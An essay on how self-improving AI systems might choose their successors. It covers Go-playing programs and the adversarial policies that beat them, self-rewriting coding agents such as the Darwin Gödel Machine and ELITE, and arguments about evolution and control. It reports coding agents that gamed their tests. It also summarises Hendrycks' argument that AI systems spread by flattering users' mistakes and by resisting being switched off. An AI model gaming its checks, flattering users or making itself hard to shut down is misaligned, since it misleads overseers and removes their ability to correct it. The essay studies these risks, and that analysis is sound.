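Elo's formula gives each player a single number, which assumes that all players can be placed on one scale of strength. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A should score 76% against C. The strategies in rock-paper-scissors can't be placed on such a scale. Suppose a parent always plays rock. Its child plays paper and wins, its grandchild plays scissors and wins, and its great-grandchild plays rock and wins. Every child has beaten its parent, but the great-grandchild plays the same strategy as the original parent.

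Real programs have had this problem. According to *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, told reporters that programs often beat their predecessor but forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. He described AlphaGo Zero as the project's first really stable system that learned from scratch. He and his colleagues report that it improved smoothly, without oscillating.

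A parent could save its ancestors and require each child to beat all of them. With 100 ancestors and 400 games against each, every child would have to play 40,000 games, so the parent would probably test it against a sample of ancestors. The parent would also have to keep the losers, which Mahoney's agents agreed to kill. Even then, the test would only cover styles of play that the lineage had already produced.

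### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found an exception to some researchers' claim that games like Go become less circular as players get stronger. KataGo, which also learns by playing itself, was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of it. During training and play, the opponent could use KataGo's network to predict the program's replies, but on the board it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

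The first opponent exploited the scoring rules that KataGo used, which give a player no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The opponent left stones scattered through KataGo's territory, lured KataGo into passing, and then passed too, which ended the game with the opponent ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

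The researchers trained a second opponent against the corrected program. This opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the opponent won 97% of games. With ten million steps per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

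The opponent loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which easily beats professionals. People can also learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker trained against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The results in the table's first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Tseng and colleagues. The attacking program is not the same in every row.

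| Program under attack | Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | Nine rounds against an attacker | 512 | 81% |
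| KataGo after the arms race | Nine rounds against an attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but every defended program still lost to new attackers, mostly through variations on the same ring. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker in the fourth row won 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 steps.

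*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines the older design with a transformer. The network significantly reduced the success rate of a ring-capturing opponent, which had averaged 70%. This is encouraging but not decisive, because Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed opponent. The hard test is withstanding an opponent trained against the new defence, and no Go program appears to have passed it by 2026.

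The arms race is the most worrying of these results for a parent choosing its successor. The final version of KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, so it would have passed a test against its old opponents, but it lost to a new one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that only meets opponents that play as it does gains little from exploring unusual positions.

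Mahoney's model would be at least as vulnerable. A child that is a slightly modified copy of its parent will probably share its blind spots, so neither will exploit them. If a random change removed the child's weakness against rings, the child would gain nothing in the match, because its parent never attacks that way. If the change also made the child slightly weaker in ordinary positions, it would be more likely to lose and die.

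A parent could train its own attackers without outside help, as happened in the arms race, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think that faster ways of finding attacks, or training methods that involve many different strategies, might eventually produce a Go program with no such weakness.

### Whether the rules of the game do the selecting

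The agents in Mahoney's model don't invent chess, so the rules of the game could seem to be the kind of outside fitness function he wanted to exclude. Suppose that in one program, agents play chess and delete themselves when they lose. In another, a genetic algorithm runs the same agents, has them play the same games and deletes the losers. If both programs make the same random changes, they will produce identical lineages, and nobody could tell from the agents' chess which program was non-evolutionary.

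The two programs differ in what determines which agent continues. In the first, the agents determine it by applying the agreement, while in the second the genetic algorithm makes the selection. The rules of chess only set the criterion. They were available from the start, and a non-evolutionary parent may inherit its criterion. The result of a game follows entirely from the rules, the players' programs and any random numbers they use, so nobody outside has to supply a judgement, as customers do in a market or voters in an election.

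AlphaGo Zero's match doesn't meet this standard. The network played the games, but engineers chose the number of games and the threshold, and a fixed program applied them. Even in Mahoney's version, the parent has little to decide once the game is over. It would have more authority if it could choose the test, for example by requiring its child to play Go as well, or to face an attacker trained to find the child's weaknesses.

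### Skill at one game and general ability

The same AlphaZero algorithm learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each, so success at chess didn't make a network any better at Go. Only the training method carried over from game to game, and people had designed that method. AlphaZero never changed it.

A better player also isn't necessarily a better parent. In Mahoney's model, a grandmaster makes its children by the same random copying as a beginner. In AlphaGo Zero, a stronger network was a somewhat better parent, because it strengthened the search, which then produced better examples for the next network to learn from. But this feedback only improves play at one game. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a survey of AI self-improvement, lists "self-play" among the terms that researchers use for very different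 ambitions, from refinement within fixed limits to open-ended recursive self-improvement. AlphaZero is an example of refinement within fixed limits.

General ability can produce skill at games more readily than skill at games can produce general ability. *Frontier coding agents can now implement an AlphaZero self*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reports that AI coding systems can now write a self-play system like AlphaZero's themselves. It treats such work as a possible early warning of recursive self-improvement, since it involves building a machine that learns.

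A match could test that ability too. Parent and child could each spend a day building a Go program on identical computers, and the two programs could then play each other. The agent that built the better program would win, even if it couldn't play Go itself. Luck in training would add to the noise, and the programs might share a blind spot. But the match would reward a skill that an agent needs to make better successors.

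## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write, run and repair software. The agent is itself software, so it can also work on its own code, and changes that make it better at coding may also make it better at producing successors. A lineage of coding agents is therefore less likely than a lineage of factoring programs to do well on its test while losing the ability to produce good successors.

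Researchers disagree about how such a parent should choose its successor. Most think someone has to run the children on programming tasks and score them, because nobody can reliably predict the effect of a change to complicated software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which sounds useful but may confuse an agent whose setup it doesn't suit. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, instead favour having the parent read its children's code and work out which changes are good, because running every child on enough tasks is expensive and a total score doesn't show which of a child's changes are worth keeping.

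### Changing the code around a fixed model

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Training a large model costs far more than editing a scaffold, which is ordinary source code that the agent can read and change. The systems below therefore keep the model fixed. Ren and colleagues write the agent at generation t as

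Aₜ = (θ, Σₜ)

where θ is the model's parameters and Σₜ is the scaffold. Only Σ has a subscript, because θ never changes.

A better scaffold can help a lot without making the model smarter. Suppose an agent's only editing tool replaces whole files. To correct one line in a 3,000-line file, the model has to write out the whole file again, and it may damage other lines. With a tool that replaces single lines, the same model can make the correction quickly and safely.

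In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), an early example of a scaffold that edits itself. It starts with a short program, the improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver can also take its own code as input. Its score is then the average score of the programs it improves on a set of tasks. If those programs average 50 points with the current improver and 60 with a new version, the new version replaces the current one and does the next round of improving.

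Zhang and colleagues object that the tasks in systems like STOP may not require the abilities needed for self-improvement. For example, an improver that excels at tuning small numerical programs may be no better at redesigning an improver. They instead test agents on repairing and extending software, which is also what an agent does when it modifies itself.

Some agents change themselves as they work, rather than only between generations. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while that program is running. Another, Live-SWE-agent, builds new tools for itself in the middle of a task.

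### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine with test results. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one deliberately simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or rewriting whole files. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, it repeats five steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
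2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive gets another 140.
5. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

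The last step lets a weak child become the ancestor of a strong agent. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A rule that kept only the higher scorer of each parent and child would have discarded both, ending the line that led to the best agent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. The agents had gained tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, a record of earlier attempts, and a procedure that makes several attempts and uses a model to pick the best.

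In a second run, on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both, so the 50 tasks were probably no easier than the rest. The best agent's higher score on them probably comes partly from adaptation to those tasks and partly from luck, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents.

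Two comparison runs tested parts of the design. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The other run had no archive and always used the latest working agent as the next parent, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. Both runs finished with lower scores than the full system. The first comparison matters more for recursive self-improvement because it suggests that better agents were also better at producing improved successors.

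The changes also helped with models and tasks that were not used in the search. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, while the starting agent with the same model solved 19.0%. On Polyglot, the best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

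These gains began from an agent that lacked tools most programmers would have given it. The final agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent and worse than the best closed ones. The archive also records every change, and Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that this record helped the researchers catch agents that had gamed their tests.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

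The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better programmer is a better parent. Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and others dropped this assumption in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, because an agent's own success rate turned out to be a poor guide to what its descendants achieve. The machine takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, give the formula for its measure of an agent a, called clade metaproductivity:

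CMP(a) = S / (S + F)

S is the number of tasks the agent and all its descendants have solved so far, and F is the number they have failed.

Suppose agent A solved 14 of 20 tasks and its children solved 10 of 40, while agent B solved 10 of 20 and its children solved 26 of 40. A is the better programmer, at 70% against 50%. But A's clade solved 24 of 60 tasks (40%), while B's solved 36 of 60 (60%), so the machine is more likely to choose B as the next parent.

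At each step, this system either creates a child or tests an existing agent on one more task, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each child on a whole batch of tasks at once. To choose an agent, it randomly draws a plausible value for each one based on the results so far and picks the highest, so an agent with few results still has a chance.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine thus tests directly whether an agent designs good successors. Its measure resembles the score in Wang's 2018 model, but the machine has to estimate it from results instead of looking it up in a finished table. For an agent with no children, the estimate rests only on the agent's own results. Iacob and colleagues cite a theorem that perfect knowledge of clade metaproductivity would be enough to implement a Gödel machine if the criterion stays fixed, but a few dozen task results fall far short of that knowledge.

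Ren and colleagues ran both machines three times on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger repairs, allowing each about 800 task attempts. Starting from 60.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached an average score of 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%. The difference is one task in 60, and each machine's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across runs, so this doesn't show that judging agents by their descendants finds better ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine took less time, 15.7 hours against 43.2, but it also ran more work in parallel.

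### Improving the improver

Skill at a job carries over to self-modification only when the job is programming. An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers doesn't become better at rewriting its own code. Hyperagents, which Jenny Zhang and others introduced in March 2026, address this by combining two agents in one program. A task agent does the job, and a meta-agent edits both the task agent's code and its own. The lineage can then improve how it produces successors, whatever its job is.

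Iacob and colleagues combined Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel search and tested the result on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. It passed 75.0% of tasks not used in the search, while the same model in a simple standard scaffold passed 68.8%.

They also repeated one of the original Hyperagents experiments, in which agents write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored these functions by how well the robot learned to walk, and the final test was whether they could also train it to jump. Three of five searches produced a robot that jumped.

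*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems like this "fully open-ended", but they are not open-ended in Chen and colleagues' stricter sense, because their scores still come from a test the meta-agent cannot change.

### Improving the evaluator

Alex Iacob told the University of Cambridge in July 2026 that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". Some jobs, such as writing papers, have no automatic test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore improves its evaluators together with the agents they judge. "Red Queen" refers to the biological hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their rivals do.

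Each candidate's code contains task agents, evaluators and a meta-agent that edits them all. The search runs in stages, and a single evaluator scores the task agents' work throughout each stage. Meanwhile, the system tests new evaluators on how well they reproduce verdicts that the researchers trust, such as the grades people gave to mathematical proofs. At the end of the stage, the best new evaluator replaces the current one if it matches those verdicts more closely. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from a lenient evaluator and a strict one aren't comparable.

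The machine compares candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate that accounts for the amount of evidence. In the main runs, this estimate is the value that the true rate exceeds with 95% probability, given the results and no prior preference. An evaluator that is right 8 times out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one that is right 70 times out of 100 gets about 0.62, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

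Errors in these estimates can still let a worse evaluator in, but only slightly worse. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the trusted verdicts, and suppose that every estimate is within η of it. The new evaluator's estimate is at least as high as the old one's, so

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If the estimates are accurate to within 3 points, the new evaluator is at most 6 points worse. This guarantee covers only work like that in the trusted set, so an evaluator could match every human grade in that set and still misjudge new kinds of proof.

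On DeepSWE, the machine added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests. Its best agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks at low reasoning effort, compared with 75.0% for the version with a fixed evaluator. Much of the benefit disappeared at high effort, where the two passed 85.7% and 82.1%, and the model in the standard scaffold passed 83.0%. Each figure comes from one search.

Results are harder to interpret on tasks that have no automatic test. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator version, at similar search cost. One of the four was the Red Queen system's own reviewer. Without it, the Red Queen writer still leads by 42% to 26%, but the strictest reviewer accepted only 2% and 1%, and no person read the papers. In proof writing, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7,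 against 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the Red Queen system's own grader, the averages are 4.03 and 4.08.

The experiment with reviewers also revealed a bias that matters for any parent that judges its own children. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator version accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen machine corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. It found a reviewer that was about equally strict with AI-written and human-written papers and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. The correction depended on the researchers noticing the bias and knowing which papers people had written.

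### Choosing changes by reading the code

Ren and colleagues published their system, ELITE, on 17 November 2026, with Schmidhuber among the authors. The name stands for Explore-then-Integrate. In each of up to ten generations, ELITE takes five steps:

1. The language model reads the agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then writes seven proposals. Each describes a weakness, a mechanism to fix it, and how to know when the work is complete.
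2. A coding agent carries out each proposal separately, starting from the same parent, which produces seven children.
3. Fixed scripts discard any child that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or has changed files it should have left alone.
4. An integrating agent reads summaries of the remaining children and the full code changes of a few. It looks for mechanisms that work well together and rejects those that duplicate each other, conflict, are incomplete or add needless complexity. It then writes the chosen mechanisms into the parent as one coherent change.
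5. More scripts briefly run the result to check that its tool calls and main loop work. If it passes, it becomes the next parent. If it fails, the old parent stays.

ELITE uses the seven children as worked examples rather than picking a winner among them. The successor is an eighth program that combines parts of the seven. No step depends on whether a child can solve a benchmark task.

One generation shows why combining versions can be better than picking a winner. The parent's command tool didn't report a program's exit code, which indicates whether the program succeeded, and it timed out when a command produced a lot of output. One child added the exit code, and another read long output continuously, so picking one child would have lost the other's repair. Ren and colleagues later tested all the versions with a command that prints 100,000 lines and then fails with code 7. Only the combined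 version returned all the lines and the code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two earlier machines, using the same starting agent and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
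| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 63.3 ± 1.2 | 62.7 ± 1.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 ± 1.7 | 65.3 ± 3.1 | 64.7 ± 1.2 |
| ELITE | 85.6 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 69.3 ± 2.3 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE trails the Darwin Gödel Machine by less than one task and the Huxley-Gödel Machine by less than two. The comparison favors the other two because they had used results on those same 60 tasks to guide their searches, while the tasks were new to ELITE.

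On the other two benchmarks, which were new to all three systems, the older machines gained almost nothing. This suggests that much of their improvement was specific to the tasks they had searched on. ELITE's worst run beat their best on both benchmarks, 72% to 68% and 68% to 66%. But every run used the same 50 tasks, so a ten-point lead is a difference of only five tasks. The standard deviations reflect variation between runs and don't show how much the scores would change with other tasks.

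With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 33.3% to 45.6%, averaged over three runs. The Darwin and Huxley machines scored higher, reaching 50.0% and 48.3% in one run each. ELITE again did better on the other two benchmarks, though it led the Huxley machine by only about three points on each. Ren and colleagues also started one run from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The agent's SWE-bench Pro score rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, so ELITE can improve an established agent as well as a deliberately bare one.

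Leaving out the task attempts saved time and money. With DeepSeek, an ELITE run took 4.9 hours, less than a third of the Huxley machine's time. It cost about $8, versus $30 for the Huxley machine and $45 for the Darwin machine. These figures depend partly on how many jobs each system ran at once.

### How much the choice contributes

After one run ended, Ren and colleagues scored the seven children from its first successful generation. The parent had solved 60.0% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. Six of its children solved between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh solved 3.3%. The combined successor solved 81.7%.

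So six of the seven proposals were large improvements before any selection took place. This is the opposite of what Mahoney feared from random changes, probably because a language model's changes draw on what people have written about software. The remaining generations added only five points, and the score fell after two of the five accepted changes. ELITE couldn't detect these drops because it never measured what its agents could do.

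Ren and colleagues also tested versions of ELITE with parts removed or replaced. They ran the full system and the version without fixed checks three times each, and every other version once.

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| One child per generation, which becomes the successor | 81.7 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Model reads seven children and picks one | 83.3 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
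| Model compares the children in pairs and picks one | 85.0 | 72.0 | 46.0 |
| Child with the best score on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| All seven proposals in a single child | 78.3 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| No structured proposals | 85.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| No fixed checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

A version with one child per generation, and so no choice between children, made most of the full system's gain on SWE-bench Pro but none on the other two benchmarks. If further runs confirm this, comparing and combining children matters mainly for finding improvements that carry over to new tasks.

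Choosing by score gave the best result on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark used for scoring, and somewhat lower results than ELITE on the other benchmarks. Choosing by score therefore still makes sense when the goal is to improve at one measurable task. The number of children mattered less. The average over the three benchmarks rose from 70.5% with three children to 76.1% with seven, and was 75.6% with nine.

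The version without fixed checks is the strongest evidence against the idea that a parent can judge a successor by reading its code alone. Its lineage ended slightly below the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro and well below it on the other two benchmarks. The integrating agent could still read all the code, but it evidently let serious faults through. The checks catch such faults partly by briefly running the successor. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the checks rejected two of seven combined successors, one for making tool calls in the wrong order and the other for exceeding a limit on calls.

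### Who chooses the successor

The table assigns the four roles in each system.

| System | Who or what proposes the change | Who or what sets the criterion | Who or what measures | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver, using a language model | People, who supply the tasks and scoring rules | The scoring rules, run on each program | The improver, which returns the version with the best score |
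| Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent | People, who choose the benchmark | The benchmark's tests | A fixed program that favours high scorers with few children |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The parent | People, who choose the benchmark | The benchmark's tests, on the agent and its descendants | A fixed program that favours successful clades |
| Hyperagents | A meta-agent that can rewrite itself | People, who choose the test | The test | A fixed program |
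| Red Queen Gödel Machine | A meta-agent that can rewrite itself | People, through trusted verdicts, and the current evaluator | The current evaluator, and tests where they exist | A fixed program, which also replaces evaluators |
| ELITE | The language model, reading the parent's code | People, who write the instructions | The integrating agent, by reading code, and fixed scripts | The integrating agent, subject to the scripts |

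In the Darwin, Huxley and Red Queen machines and in Hyperagents, a program that the agents can't change decides which of them produce offspring. This resembles selective breeding, except that the agents design the offspring themselves. Mahoney's exclusion of genetic algorithms covers these systems, even though their changes are far from random. The Red Queen machine comes closer to his model because the lineage produces its own evaluators, but human judgments still determine which evaluator is used.

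In STOP, the parent chooses its successor by comparing scores from tests that people wrote. In ELITE, the agent uses its own judgement instead of scores. This makes ELITE the closest published answer to Mahoney's question, but whether it fully qualifies depends on how much of that judgement people supplied in advance.

### What people supplied to ELITE

Mahoney's conditions allow ELITE to use a language model trained on human text and code, so its gains may largely come from adding good practice that the model learned in training. Reporting exit codes and reading long output, for example, are standard features of tools that people have written, and the model could recognise them as improvements without discovering anything. The run that started from mini-swe-agent is some evidence against this explanation, since experienced programmers designed that scaffold, though even a good scaffold may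 lack many known features.

The parent also inherits the fixed scripts, much as a Gödel machine inherits its axioms, and ELITE's instructions forbid the agent to alter them. The scripts contain no information about which child is the better programmer, but the lineage declined without them, so they are an essential part of the judging as well as a safety precaution.

A more serious limit is that the judge never improves, because the same model compares the children in every generation using the same instructions. A later agent may have better tools for looking at code, but its ability to understand that code is still limited by the model. Ren and colleagues expect the nature of progress to change once the obvious faults are gone, because the remaining problems will depend on how agents behave during tasks and how their mechanisms interact. Such problems are hard to find by reading code. An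 archive of earlier agents, which they suggest as an extension, would allow the lineage to return to an older design, but it wouldn't improve the judge's ability to understand the designs it compares.

Ren and colleagues also didn't test whether ELITE's later agents are better at improving agents than its first one. That would require a comparison like Zhang and colleagues', in which the original agent makes every change. Without it, the ten generations of improvement could be the work of agents no better at making improvements than the first, which would fall short of recursive self-improvement.

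Mahoney's hardest case, a parent judging a child more intelligent than itself, doesn't arise in any of these systems, because parent and child use the same language model. The child has better tools and procedures, which the parent can understand. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will rewrite their own training code and produce new models. A parent that did this could still read the training code, but the child's abilities would lie in billions of numerical parameters, which are far harder to read than a scaffold. The parent would probably have to run the child to find out what the child can do.

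## The argument that the environment selects in the end and control is hard

Natural selection produced human intelligence even though no one could test for it. No ape could have picked which of its offspring would lead to physicists, but apes that coped better left more descendants. On 20 June 2008 Mahoney asked on the SL4 mailing list how people could collectively test for an intelligence greater than the collective intelligence of all humanity. People may be unable to, but such a system could still outcompete its rivals and spread.

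Some people conclude that the environment selects in the end, whatever a parent AI decides, because it determines which lineages survive. They often conflate three claims that need separate support: that the environment selects among AI systems at all, that this selection outweighs the choices of parents and developers, and that nobody can steer it.

### A regress of criteria

A parent may apply a bad criterion perfectly. Suppose it always keeps the child that writes the shortest programs, and after twenty generations the programs are tiny but very slow. A critic may object that the parent should have measured useful work per hour, but justifying that measure requires a further standard, which can be questioned in turn. The chain has to stop at a criterion that nobody has checked against another. According to the regress argument, survival then determines which of these final criteria remain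 in use, because lineages whose criterion served them badly die out.

The chain of design can also be traced backwards, from a machine to its designer and then to whatever made the designer. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine* that even if intelligent aliens had been designed by other aliens, the chain almost certainly began with natural selection, the only known natural process that produces complex working parts.

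*Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that keeping a fully autonomous AI from causing human extinction would require a controller to correct its errors. A controller capable of this would itself have to be a fully autonomous AI, or merge with one, so it would need a controller too. One objection, presented alongside the argument, is that the chain of controllers could end with one that never changes. It could keep redundant copies of itself to repair any damage, while the systems it controls remain free to adapt.

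The objection points to a weakness in all these versions. They show that every parent relies on something it hasn't justified, but a chain of justification can stop at a criterion that designers wrote, just as a proof stops at its axioms. Survival also doesn't show that a criterion is good. It can't even influence which criteria remain unless there are several lineages with different criteria and the differences affect which lineages last. For example, two lineages might run on a sealed computer with a guaranteed power supply, one breeding short programs and the other fast ones. Both would run until somebody turned the machine off, so neither would outlive the other because of its criterion.

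Mahoney conceded only that outside events may kill a child, not that such deaths would follow a pattern. *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes much further, arguing that nobody can replace evolution in the physical world the way a programmer can replace an evolutionary algorithm with a better one. An AI could run code that introduces new code, but all of it would still be subject to selection, because the code that ends up existing more is by definition the code selected. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* adds that an AI's code has effects in the world beyond those its own learning process takes into account. Some of these effects will help the code persist or multiply.

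Selection is very hard to avoid if it happens whenever some code becomes more common than other code. But this definition also covers a parent AI that deletes nine of its children and copies the tenth. Since the definition counts the parent's own choices as selection, it can't show that the environment overrides them.

### Slow selection outside, fast selection inside

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* offers a useful way to think about how much freedom selection leaves a parent. It argues that many systems combine two levels of optimisation. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it selects on real outcomes such as death or bankruptcy. The inner level learns quickly from much richer information, but it may pursue the wrong goal. The outer level limits how far the inner one can go astray.

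He illustrates the outer level's slowness with a business whose only feedback is whether it has gone bankrupt. Its managers may make billions of decisions about whom to hire, what to advertise and which shops to rent, but from that one bit of information they can't tell whether the accountant or the location ruined them. If thousands of businesses try different things, good decisions will be more common among the survivors, but learning this way is extremely expensive.

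In these terms, a parent's test is the inner level and the survival of its lineage is the outer one. The parent may compare thousands of children on thousands of tasks in the time it takes the environment to eliminate one lineage. It can therefore select children by a criterion that has little to do with survival, provided it can still pay for its computers. Similarly, natural selection shaped human brains but doesn't directly control people's behavior, and many people use contraception. The parent's choices can easily outweigh the environment's effects over a few generations, but the environment has more influence over many generations if it keeps favoring the same traits.

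Branwen also explains why markets may be a poor guide to how strongly selection would affect AI. Companies vary and the market selects among them, but they can't copy themselves. When a large company spins off a division, the new firm may have none of the qualities that made the old one successful. Branwen thinks this is why the best-run companies of fifty years ago haven't filled every industry with their descendants. But he notes that anyone can copy software such as AlphaZero indefinitely without loss. Selection among AI systems could therefore be far more effective than selection among the companies that make them.

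### The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 1998, ten years before Mahoney's question, members of the Extropians mailing list argued over whether a self-improving AI would escape evolution. Yudkowsky thought it would develop differently from humanity. He described humans as A optimised by B, because evolution had optimised them, and a self-improving AI as C optimised by C, because it would optimise itself.

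The economist Robin Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity*, a message of 10 September, that AIs would be subject to selection "just as humans have been". Something would code for their structure, as genes do for ours, and structures that reproduced more would become more common in later AIs. He said that evolution would occur, though it might be Lamarckian, with parents passing on traits they acquire during their lives.

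Yudkowsky disagreed the same day. He wrote that "Lamarckian evolution", applied to a single entity, would cover every kind of improvement, and that an AI that didn't reproduce and had no random mutations would not be evolving in the usual sense. He also doubted that anyone would have the computing power to run a thousand evolving AIs before they had enough to build one that could improve itself.

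Hanson was right about mutation, because Lewontin's conditions require systems to vary but don't require the variation to be random. An AI that designs its descendants carefully can therefore still take part in an evolutionary process. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has since modeled this case mathematically (2026). He replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible programs, in which each program determines the design of its descendants. People keep partial control by deciding how to divide a limited supply of computing among the programs.

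Harris finds that fitness, the score by which people allocate computing, need not rise over time. For example, one program may score 90 but design children that score 60, while another scores 70 and designs children that score 80. The first program gets more computing even though its descendants will be worse. A deliberate redesign may also change a lineage irreversibly, whereas random mutations are usually small and can often be reversed.

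Yudkowsky's point about reproduction is harder to answer, because if one AI keeps rewriting itself and never has a rival, there is no population in which one variant could displace another. Mutation and selection are also separate issues for Mahoney's purposes. A parent can design its children intelligently, as Yudkowsky expected, and the environment can still determine which designs become common, as Hanson expected.

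Forecasters like to reason from selection because they can do it without understanding how an AI thinks. Finney (1998), another member of the list, suggested that people might be like ants compared with such minds and still be able to predict some of their behaviour from basic principles of selection, just as ants can predict some human behaviour. To make such predictions reliably, forecasters need to know what the environment rewards.

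### Why an unwanted trait can spread

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) tries to work out which traits natural selection would favor in AI systems. He argues that these systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They will vary, because armies, companies and individuals will want different systems. New systems will resemble older ones, because developers modify earlier versions, reuse their designs and data, or imitate successful rivals. And some systems will spread further than others. Hendrycks stresses that the second condition doesn't require reproduction, only that each generation resemble the previous one, as successive versions of a web browser do.

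Hendrycks then argues that the traits that spread will often be ones nobody wanted. A system can gain users by merely appearing useful. If people reward an AI for answers they believe to be right, they will sometimes reward it for repeating their own mistakes. A system that is awkward to switch off is likely to last longer than one that is easy to remove. A system can behave in these ways without wanting to survive. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it helps the system spread, in the same sense that a lion is selfish when it kills another male's cubs.

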